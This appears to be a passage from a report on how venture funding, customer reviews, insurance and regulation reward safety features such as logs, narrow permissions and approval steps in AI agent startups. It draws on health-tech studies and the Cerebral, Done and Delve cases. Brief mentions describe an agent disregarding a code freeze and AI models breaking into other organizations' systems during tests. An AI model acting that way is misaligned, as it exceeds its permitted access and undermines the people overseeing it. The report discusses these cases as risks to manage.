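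The technical lessons apply more directly to AI agents. Zenefits had a written licensing policy long before its sales software enforced it, and Replit's code freeze was also an instruction that the software did not enforce. A customer who wants an agent to pay only approved suppliers should therefore try to make it pay an unapproved one, then check the bank's records as well as the agent's log.

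## Venture funding and evidence in health technology

Researchers in health technology have compared companies' funding or ownership with measures of how well their products are tested or how often they fail. Nobody seems to have done this for agent startups. A clinical trial, like an approval step or a log, takes a startup time and money before it brings in customers, although a trial isn't a safety feature.

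### Funding and clinical evidence

Day, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, studied 224 US companies that sell digital products for preventing, diagnosing or treating illness. Each had raised at least one round of $2 million or more, and together they had raised $8.2 billion, an average of about $37 million. The researchers gave each company a "clinical robustness" score, equal to its number of registered clinical trials plus its number of filings with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. The score doesn't depend on the trials' results, so a company with two trials and one filing scores 3 even if both trials showed that its product doesn't work.

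| Clinical robustness score | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 44% |
| 1 | 34 | 15% |
| 2 to 4 | 47 | 21% |
| 5 to 9 | 32 | 14% |
| 10 or more | 13 | 6% |

Ninety-eight companies raised money with neither trials nor filings, so investors evidently didn't insist on them. Thirty-two of these companies still made numerical claims on their websites about improving patients' health.

Day and colleagues report no correlation between a company's score and its total funding, but their *r*² of 0.08 corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28. Differences in funding account for about 8 percent of the variation in scores. In a sample of 224 companies, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that large, although a few companies with very large funding rounds or many trials could. The paper gives no significance tests.

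The correlation is presumably positive, but that wouldn't prove that investors reward evidence, because companies with more money can afford more trials. Older companies have also had more time to raise money and run trials, and a company's age correlated more strongly with its score (*r*² of 0.18) than its funding did.

Even a correlation of exactly zero between evidence and funding could have several explanations. The simplest is that investors neither reward nor penalize evidence. This would still put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a trial uses up money they could have spent on growth. Investors might instead reward evidence in some companies and penalize it in others. If companies that sell to hospitals raised an extra $5 million for each trial, while companies that sell to consumers raised $5 million less because the trial delayed their launch, the two effects could cancel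 out. Investors might also use evidence to decide which companies to fund but not how much to give them, which a study of funded companies would miss.

In *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*, Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023) argue that the score suits companies whose services need FDA approval but not the many whose services don't. They would also count other evidence, such as accreditations. They work for a digital health company whose services don't need approval, so they have an interest in a broader score. Still, their objection seems right, because a company that helps patients find a doctor could be excellent and score 0.

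### Billion-dollar companies and their publications

A 2019 study by Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and John Ioannidis of Stanford University examined 47 health companies that venture investors had valued at more than $1 billion, of which 18 were still private and 29 had been through an exit. Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that 22 of the 47 had no highly cited paper (at least 50 citations). The researchers found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications.

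*Voice is the New Blood*, a paper about startups that diagnose illness from people's voices, treats it as established that publishing has no effect on a company's valuation, but 47 companies are too few to support that conclusion. Day and colleagues' data showed a correlation of 0.28 between scores and funding, and a study of 47 companies would miss a correlation of that strength about half the time.

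Counting papers is also a crude test. According to MedTech Dive, the private companies published 425 papers, but 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies produced nearly half of them. Oscar Health, a health insurer, published none, and Zocdoc, which books doctors' appointments, published one, but neither company needs a medical journal to show that its product works.

Venture investors made similar objections. The Stanford Daily reports that Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners called publications "one small piece" of what makes private research rigorous. An investor can read a startup's unpublished data under a confidentiality agreement, much as a customer can inspect an agent's log that the public never sees. Ioannidis replied that he didn't expect startups to become "publication factories" and that a single well-documented paper could be enough. His concern goes back to Theranos, the blood-testing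 company that reached a $9 billion valuation without peer-reviewed research. Its technology turned out not to work, and investors' private checks had evidently failed.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

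Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. After adjusting for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a public company's device as for a private company's, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.4 to 14.6. If the raw difference was about as large as the adjusted one, public companies recalled roughly 10 percent of their devices and private companies roughly 2 percent.

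Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed public companies to launch faster, but they didn't test this. Those investors would be stock-market shareholders, not venture funds. Venture-backed startups would be in the private group, which had far fewer recalls. That group also includes private companies with no venture money, so the study can't show whether venture-backed devices are safer or more dangerous than others.

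The type of product could explain part of the gap. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that 12.1 percent of those combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only devices. If large public companies make more of the devices with hardware, such as scanners, they would have more recalls even if they were as careful as other companies. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this or for how many units each company sold, which matters because more people have a chance to notice a fault in a widely used device.

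Both studies found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In the newer one, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. The difference shrank once the researchers accounted for other features. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 percent chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance if it had one. The margins of error for these estimates overlapped almost completely.

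A recall also depends on someone finding the fault, so a company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them than a careless one. Similarly, a startup that keeps a full log of its agents' actions would discover more wrong payments than one that keeps none. A researcher who compared only reported errors could wrongly conclude that logging makes agents worse.

### Prescription targets at Cerebral

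An agreement between the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (2024) and the online mental health company Cerebral shows in unusual detail how pressure for growth changes a product, something none of these studies does. Cerebral admitted the facts in the agreement, and in return the office agreed not to prosecute.

Cerebral sold monthly subscriptions and matched patients with doctors and nurse practitioners who could prescribe drugs by video. It had raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the pandemic, according to Healthcare Dive. In 2021, its chief executive learned that the share of first visits ending in a prescription had fallen from about 95 percent to 91 percent. He believed patients who got drugs stayed subscribed longer, so he called the metric the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY" and set a target of 95 percent. The target did not account for whether a patient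 needed medication, and Cerebral did not consult its board of clinical advisers before setting it.

Managers called clinicians with low prescribing rates. Supervisors had to speak to any clinician who sent more than 20 percent of new patients away without a prescription, and could discipline those who had no good clinical reason. From January 2022, supervisors could earn bonuses for raising their teams' rates. The prescribing rate still fell to about 83 percent by December 2021 and didn't recover, partly because clinicians objected.

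Cerebral's second target, for stimulant prescriptions, had more effect. The company found that patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were 5 to 8 percent more likely to stay if they received a controlled drug, usually a stimulant such as Adderall. In November 2021, about 53 percent of patients with ADHD and no other condition had a stimulant prescription, and the company wanted to raise that to nearly 100 percent. Doctors generally suggest stimulants first for such patients, so some increase could have been medically appropriate. But Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians about patients who hadn't been prescribed a stimulant. By its own count, emails about 800 patients in one month led to 240 prescriptions that clinicians would not otherwise have written.

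Meanwhile, the checks that should have caught misuse were weak:

- Cerebral had thousands of duplicate patient accounts and did not fully deal with them until at least early 2022. At least one patient obtained stimulants from several clinicians after the company had already flagged that patient for misusing them.
- Patients who were refused a drug could ask for a different clinician.
- Clinicians had to check a state database of earlier prescriptions before prescribing a controlled drug. Cerebral paid them $10 for each check, but only for ADHD patients, and executives recognized that this could encourage ADHD diagnoses.
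- In the fall of 2021, Cerebral loosened its hiring standards to keep up with demand. The share of applicants it rejected for lack of experience fell from 6–8 percent to about 1 percent.

In March 2022, senior staff at Cerebral warned the chief executive that a "growth at all costs" mentality was putting the company's existence at risk. Cerebral dismissed him in May and stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October. Under the 2024 agreement, it gave up $3.65 million in proceeds. The prosecutors also set a $2.9 million penalty but deferred it because Cerebral couldn't afford to pay. Shavell described this problem with companies whose assets are too small to pay what they owe.

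The agreement attributes Cerebral's prescription targets to patient retention and revenue and doesn't mention any investor. The company's investors may have wanted this growth, or they may not have known about the targets. Zenefits is better evidence of an investor's influence, because its founder described the advice he received.

The link to investors is more explicit at Done, a rival ADHD company, but it comes from the founder's ambitions. In July 2026, a court sentenced Done's founder, Ruthia He, to six years in prison and its former clinical president to two. According to DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced* (2026), the goal was a valuation of more than $1 billion, and the defendants hoped to raise money from investors by offering easy access to stimulants. Done built an "auto-refill" feature that generated a message requesting the next prescription,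 which clinicians then signed, some at a rate of one every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and some refills continued after the patient had died. Investor influence is hardest to detect when, as here, a founder designs a product to attract future investors. The case doesn't show that any investor asked for the feature or would have approved of it.

At both companies, a licensed person approved every prescription, so a survey of product features would have recorded an approval step. The companies weakened that step through targets, pay and short appointments. An agent startup could do the same without removing anything from its product. If the invoice startup paid its own reviewers $0.50 for each invoice they approved and nothing for those they rejected, it could still truthfully describe human review in its documentation.

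The prosecutions don't seem to have ended such practices. Semuels (2026) found in *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* that online prescribing sites were still flourishing with little medical oversight a month after the Done sentences.

### When a regulator has to approve the product first

Investors tie funding to evidence when a startup can't sell anything without it. According to *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*, a Series A of $5 million to $10 million for a company that makes nervous system implants usually depends on milestones such as successful animal tests, the FDA's permission to try the device in people, and promising results from a first small trial. If the main trial will be expensive, a Series B of $10 million to $30 million depends on the results of the small one. This is the staged funding that Kerr and colleagues described, but with a clinical test. Implant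 companies have no customers at this stage, so investors can't use a milestone such as reaching 13 customers, as they might for a software startup.

Chandra, Foroughi and Mostrom (2022) found in *Venture Capital-Led Entrepreneurship in Health Care* that about 60 percent of the venture money in their health data went to companies working on drugs, 20 percent to medical devices and 20 percent to health care delivery. They expect venture investors to prefer products that reach the market quickly, which should count against drugs, but they suggest that investors may be able to keep more of the value that drugs and devices create. So investors will pay for years of trials if the reward is large enough, but required trials don't create that reward by themselves.

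Some venture money may also go to other sectors instead. Health care's share of all venture deals fell from 33 percent in 2003 to 14 percent in 2019, although the number of health deals kept growing. Other sectors grew faster, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign of better returns there, and this could explain the falling share even if regulation had no effect. The Gray Sheet's *Industry Survey* summarizes an older industry survey in which an estimated 42 percent of US venture firms planned to cut their device investments because they saw FDA rules as costly and arbitrary. The device industry wanted looser rules, so its survey may be biased.

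The best evidence on this question comes from cases in which the FDA relaxed its requirements. The agency puts devices in three classes, from low-risk Class I, for which companies mostly just have to register their facilities, to high-risk Class III, for which they generally need clinical evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites an earlier survey of mostly young companies, which spent an average of $24 million to meet FDA requirements for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. He compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it didn't move.

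| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| New companies entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Patents | Up sharply, along with FDA submissions (140–315%) | Up modestly |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Significant fall |

Rogers measured companies and patents, not venture funding. But small and inexperienced companies responded most, and they are the most likely to need outside money, so strict approval seems to have kept many of them out of the market. Rogers attributes the more surprising result, the fall in serious adverse events, partly to liability, because companies in Class I lose the legal defense of having met the FDA's requirements and so have more to fear from lawsuits.

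### What a required test would change for agents

Regulatory approval leads investors to fund only the evidence that the regulator requires. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). The approval process has also handled few agents so far. Of the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by March 2025, *Mapping AI startup investment and innovation in healthcare* classed only seven as autonomous or agentic.

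Most business agents need no approval before sale, so investors in the invoice startup have no equivalent of the small trial to wait for. A law could change that by requiring every payment agent to block at least 95 of 100 fake invoices before anyone could buy it. In the earlier example, the startup could connect 13 customers in 26 weeks with administrator logins but only 8 with narrow permissions. If only the version with narrow permissions passed the test, the startup could connect 8 customers with it and none with administrator logins, so even an investor who cared only about growth would want narrow permissions.

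The test's effect would depend on its details. If the startup only had to show that its agent was equivalent to an existing one, it could choose a rival that also asked for an administrator login. If the test covered only fake invoices, investors would have no new reason to pay for a log. If passing cost $24 million, as in Class II, that would be about the median AI startup's valuation at seed. But the price could be much lower, because testing an agent on fake invoices should be far cheaper than testing a device on patients.

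Without such a test, agent startups are in roughly the same position as makers of Class I devices, whose safety depends more on the threat of lawsuits. Rogers found that the safety gains in Class I came mainly from larger companies, as Shavell's argument would predict. He also found that looser rules worked best for mature devices, whose failure modes were already well known. Most agent startups are small, and people are still discovering how agents fail.

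## Whether customers, insurers and law change what investors reward

Most agent startups can sell without a regulator's approval, but a missing log or permission control could still cost them enough for investors to notice. Customers can refuse to buy, insurers can charge more, and courts and regulators can impose penalties. Limited partners can also put conditions on the money they give to venture funds.

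### Corporate security reviews

Large companies usually review a software supplier's security before they sign a contract. Their security staff send a questionnaire, ask for documents such as a SOC 2 report, and can hold up the sale until they are satisfied with the answers. If they asked the invoice startup for a sample log and a demonstration that its agent can't pay an unlisted account, the startup could lose sales within weeks because of a missing control. Its investors would then see the problem in its revenue.

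Recent incidents have given customers more reason to ask about safety features. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems during tests. It advises companies to find out what an agent might do once connected to their systems, and how quickly they could stop it. One engineer it quotes warns that an agent can compound a mistake by acting on it. For example, an invoice agent that misread an error message from the bank might send the same payment five times.

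Many buyers may ask for much less than that advice suggests. Chio, who runs Coverbase, writes that corporate purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report, then relax and move on once they have it. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the report leaves out risks specific to agents.

Suppose ten large companies are considering the invoice agent. All ten want a SOC 2 report, and one also wants a full log, which takes four months to build. A founder with six months of cash will get the report first, because it makes nine sales possible and the log adds only one. Customer pressure has influenced the founder, but the result is a compliance report instead of a safety feature.

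### The allegations against Delve

Demand for certificates also created a market for getting them quickly. Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Chio, and its backers included Y Combinator and Insight Partners. Delve promises on its website that customers can "close deals quicker".

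In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused Delve of fraud. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the client mainly claimed that Delve generated fake compliance reports and relied on auditors who were fronts for dubious foreign firms. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493. DeepDelver also writes that the founders answered hard questions by naming well-known customers such as Lovable and Bland, two AI agent startups.

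Delve denies the allegations. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. It attributes the similar wording to standard lists of controls and the auditors' own templates, and says customers were supposed to edit the pre-filled documents it gave them. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, calls the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, but concedes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company offered customers free repeat audits, removed some auditors from its network and halted automation that interacted with audits.

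Y Combinator, an investor in Delve, distanced itself from the company over compliance allegations, but only after posts about them had drawn millions of views. It removed Delve from its directory, which Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar called "parting ways".

Delve is right that similar wording doesn't prove fraud, since two companies can use the same list of controls. Identical testing is harder to defend. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, explains that auditors break professional standards if they produce identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests instead of tailoring their work to each client. The AICPA, the accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, has told the reviewers who check audit firms that reading one report is often not enough. If they suspect a problem, they may compare several, often about five.

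A random sample of five reports would catch a firm that copies a lot but could easily miss one that copies occasionally. If half of a firm's reports came from the same template, the sample would include at least two of them 81 percent of the time, but if only a fifth did, the chance would be 26 percent.

The case is relevant to agents even if Delve's account is correct. Investors funded speed in compliance, as they do elsewhere, and customers apparently wanted the document more than the checks behind it. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) warns companies not to treat a SOC 2 report as a formality when they review suppliers. Sacra expects the scandal to help more established compliance companies such as Vanta. Investors valued Vanta's rival Drata at $2 billion in 2022, about 66 times its annual revenue, so they will evidently fund compliance as a business.

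### How an insurance premium could reward a permission

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that a company pays now. The invoice startup in the earlier example gained $70,000 by postponing its narrow permission, which left a 4 percent chance of a $3.5 million theft. Suppose the permission would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, and an insurer charges its expected payout plus 20 percent.

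| | Premium without the permission | Premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers the full $3.5 million | $168,000 | $21,000 | $147,000 |
| Policy covers only the first $1 million | $48,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |

With full coverage, the startup saves more by building the permission now than it gains by waiting, but it would still wait with the smaller policy. The premium also appears in the startup's accounts, so even an investor who looks only at costs would have a reason to prefer the permission.

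A lower premium encourages a startup to build the permission feature only if the startup has to buy insurance. As Shavell showed, a company that can lose no more than $1 million has little reason to pay for $3.5 million of coverage, although a large customer could require it in the contract. The insurer also has to know which startups have the feature, because building it saves no money if every startup is charged the same premium.

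### Certifying and insuring agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, is trying to solve that second problem. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company tests agents against the standard and offers liability coverage to vendors and their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

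AIUC-1 comes much closer to the three safety features than SOC 2 does. It has more than 50 controls. Judging by summaries from Aguardic and Open Cybersecurity, they include:

- logs of the model's activity
- limits on unsafe tool calls, which could cover a payment to an unlisted account
- human review of high-risk outputs
- a way for the user to pause, stop or redirect the agent

ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, has used the certificate to qualify for insurance on what its agents do. Certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AiNews, and AIUC retests certified agents every quarter, according to Zeltser. ElevenLabs is evidence that a venture-backed company will pay for such checks when it wants large customers. The Cloud Security Alliance considers the certificate a strong fit for regulated industries such as health care and finance. A plumbing firm that buys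 an agent to handle invoices is less likely to ask for the certificate.

Zeltser has several objections. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. The invoice startup could get a version with narrow permissions certified, then connect it to customers' systems with administrator logins. The seller also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Finally, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

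AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified dangerous agents, because their insurance business would have to pay for the accidents. This is a better safeguard than rating agencies had, but its strength depends on the share of each claim that AIUC itself pays. If other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC could still profit from selling certificates too easily.

### Coverage that ignores AI and policies that exclude it

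Most insurance doesn't yet cost careful startups less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, argues that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90 percent of that exposure may be in "silent" coverage, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. A startup with such a policy pays the same premium whether or not it has a log.

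AIUC would gain if companies bought separate AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry think the warnings are overblown. But insurers do seem worried, since they anticipate claims of several million dollars if people sue AI developers, according to Prickett (2026) in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers*.

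Some insurers are responding by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, a standard form has let them exclude injuries, property damage and advertising harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. That form wouldn't matter much to the invoice startup, whose mistakes cost money but don't injure anyone or damage property. Insurers may handle those losses under professional liability, crime or cyber policies. Rosanes cites research by the insurance broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers were moving from not mentioning AI to either explicitly covering it or completely excluding it. The law firm Fenwick warns that policyholders can miss the change, because an insurer may narrow a definition or add a question to the application form without adding an obvious AI exclusion.

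An insurance exclusion for AI agents leaves the loss with the startup or its customer and doesn't reward either for preventing it. It could still help indirectly if a customer's finance department learns that its policy no longer covers agents and starts asking the startup for a supplier list and an approval step. If the customer never reads the policy, nothing changes until there is a loss.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They worked mainly from insurers' public statements, so their results don't show which claims insurers would pay. One threat they discuss is an agent that can read private data, encounter content from strangers and communicate with the outside world, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The invoice agent does all three when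 it reads the accounts, opens emailed invoices and sends instructions to the bank. Leung and colleagues think such an agent needs controls before insurers cover it. If insurers followed that advice, a startup would need something like the narrow permission before it could buy a policy.

Leung and colleagues see a harder problem in the few AI models that most agents depend on. An insurer can usually cover a thousand startups because they don't all fail at once, but one faulty model update could cause losses at hundreds of them in the same week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on standards, incident data and pricing. Until then, insurance is more likely to affect how startups prevent modest thefts than how they prevent disasters.

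### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires its developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and stopping it. The article also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, so an approval step that a clerk clicks through without reading might not be enough.

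Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. A startup whose agent ranks job applicants would need logs and human oversight, but the invoice startup probably wouldn't. TrustAI Consulting notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no specific requirements under the Act, and gives inventory management as an example.

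Even the startup with the hiring agent has more time than it expected. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27 (Cooley) and delayed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses (the Slovenian regulator AKOS) and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Council of the EU). The amendments also ease requirements for some kinds of business (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

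The delay matters more for the next funding round than for the investor's final return. If the hiring startup raises a seed round today and a Series A in 26 weeks, it can finish both before the rules apply. But a venture fund may hold its shares for most of a decade, and a company buying the startup in 2030 will presumably check whether the product can legally be sold in Europe. An investor who thinks that far ahead has a reason to want the log now, especially if it would be harder to add later.

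The fines themselves may not worry investors much. Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps a startup's fine for breaking these rules at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A startup with €2 million in revenue could therefore owe at most €60,000. An order to take the product off the market would cost it far more.

In 2022, while the EU AI Act was still a draft, the German organization appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI startups and 15 venture investors. A third of the startups thought their systems would count as high-risk, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent. About 11 of the 15 investors expected the law to make European AI startups less competitive, but the survey didn't track whether they later avoided high-risk startups. Y Combinator's more recent request for offline AI suggests that at least some investors don't avoid demanding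 customers.

### Lawsuits in the US and Canada

The US has no general federal law like the AI Act, but existing laws can apply to companies that build on AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, for discrimination. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted on the employers' behalf. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over seek to join. Workday denies the claims, and these rulings don't decide whether it discriminated. But they suggest that a software company may be sued as well as its customers.

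The business that buys an agent from a startup is often still the first to pay for the agent's mistakes. Rosanes describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by its chatbot, because the airline was responsible for what appeared on its website. A business that expects to pay for such mistakes has a reason to demand controls from the startup or a promise to cover the loss.

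Rosanes also reports that AIUC expects disputes over who is at fault for an accident. The customer may blame the software, and the startup may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access. If the invoice agent pays a thief, its log could show whether the customer had added the thief's account to the supplier list or the agent had paid an account that wasn't on it, which would help whichever side was not at fault. A startup that suspects its own agent is at fault has less reason to keep good records, unless the law or the customer's contract requires them.

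### What limited partners ask of venture funds

Limited partners can influence many startups at once through the funds they invest in. Project Liberty Institute and VentureESG, the network now called Reframe Venture, announced a survey of American and European limited partners in February 2025. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI & Data*, reports that 75 percent of respondents considered failing to address the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. The organizers had talked with more than 50 institutions, but the announcement doesn't give the number of survey respondents.

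Fehlinger later described the result more broadly in ImpactAlpha, saying that three in four limited partners were concerned about the "systemic risks" that AI poses across their funds. The announcement mentions concerns about mental health, polarization and people's control over their data, which an approval step on payments wouldn't address. A limited partner could have all of these concerns without considering whether an agent keeps a log.

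Eighty-eight percent of respondents wanted evidence-based due diligence questions about data and AI that they could put to venture funds, but they were less equipped to judge the answers. One European state investor told the organizers, "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like". Neither the announcement nor Fehlinger's later article gives an example of a limited partner that refused to invest in a fund, or attached a condition, because of AI.

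Limited partners can attach conditions to their investments. They can use PRI's questionnaire for venture funds to ask whether a fund will put responsible-investment commitments into the partnership agreement or into side letters, which are separate contracts with individual limited partners. One such commitment gives limited partners the right to hear about serious incidents, which can include cybersecurity breaches at the startups. The questionnaire also covers whether a fund writes such terms into its deals with startups and whether they are legally binding. It dates from 2021 and doesn't mention AI, but a pension fund could add a question about agents' permissions.

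The pension fund has to persuade the venture firm to accept a condition like this, and the firm then has to persuade a founder who may have other offers. The pension fund has most of its bargaining power before it commits its money. If it signs in 2026 without mentioning agents, it may have to wait until the firm raises its next fund to negotiate one.

The few venture firms that attract most of the new money can choose their limited partners. A pension fund that insists on approval steps might lose its place in one of their funds to an investor that doesn't. A smaller firm that needs the money would be more likely to agree, but would have less power to impose the condition on a startup that several larger funds want to back.
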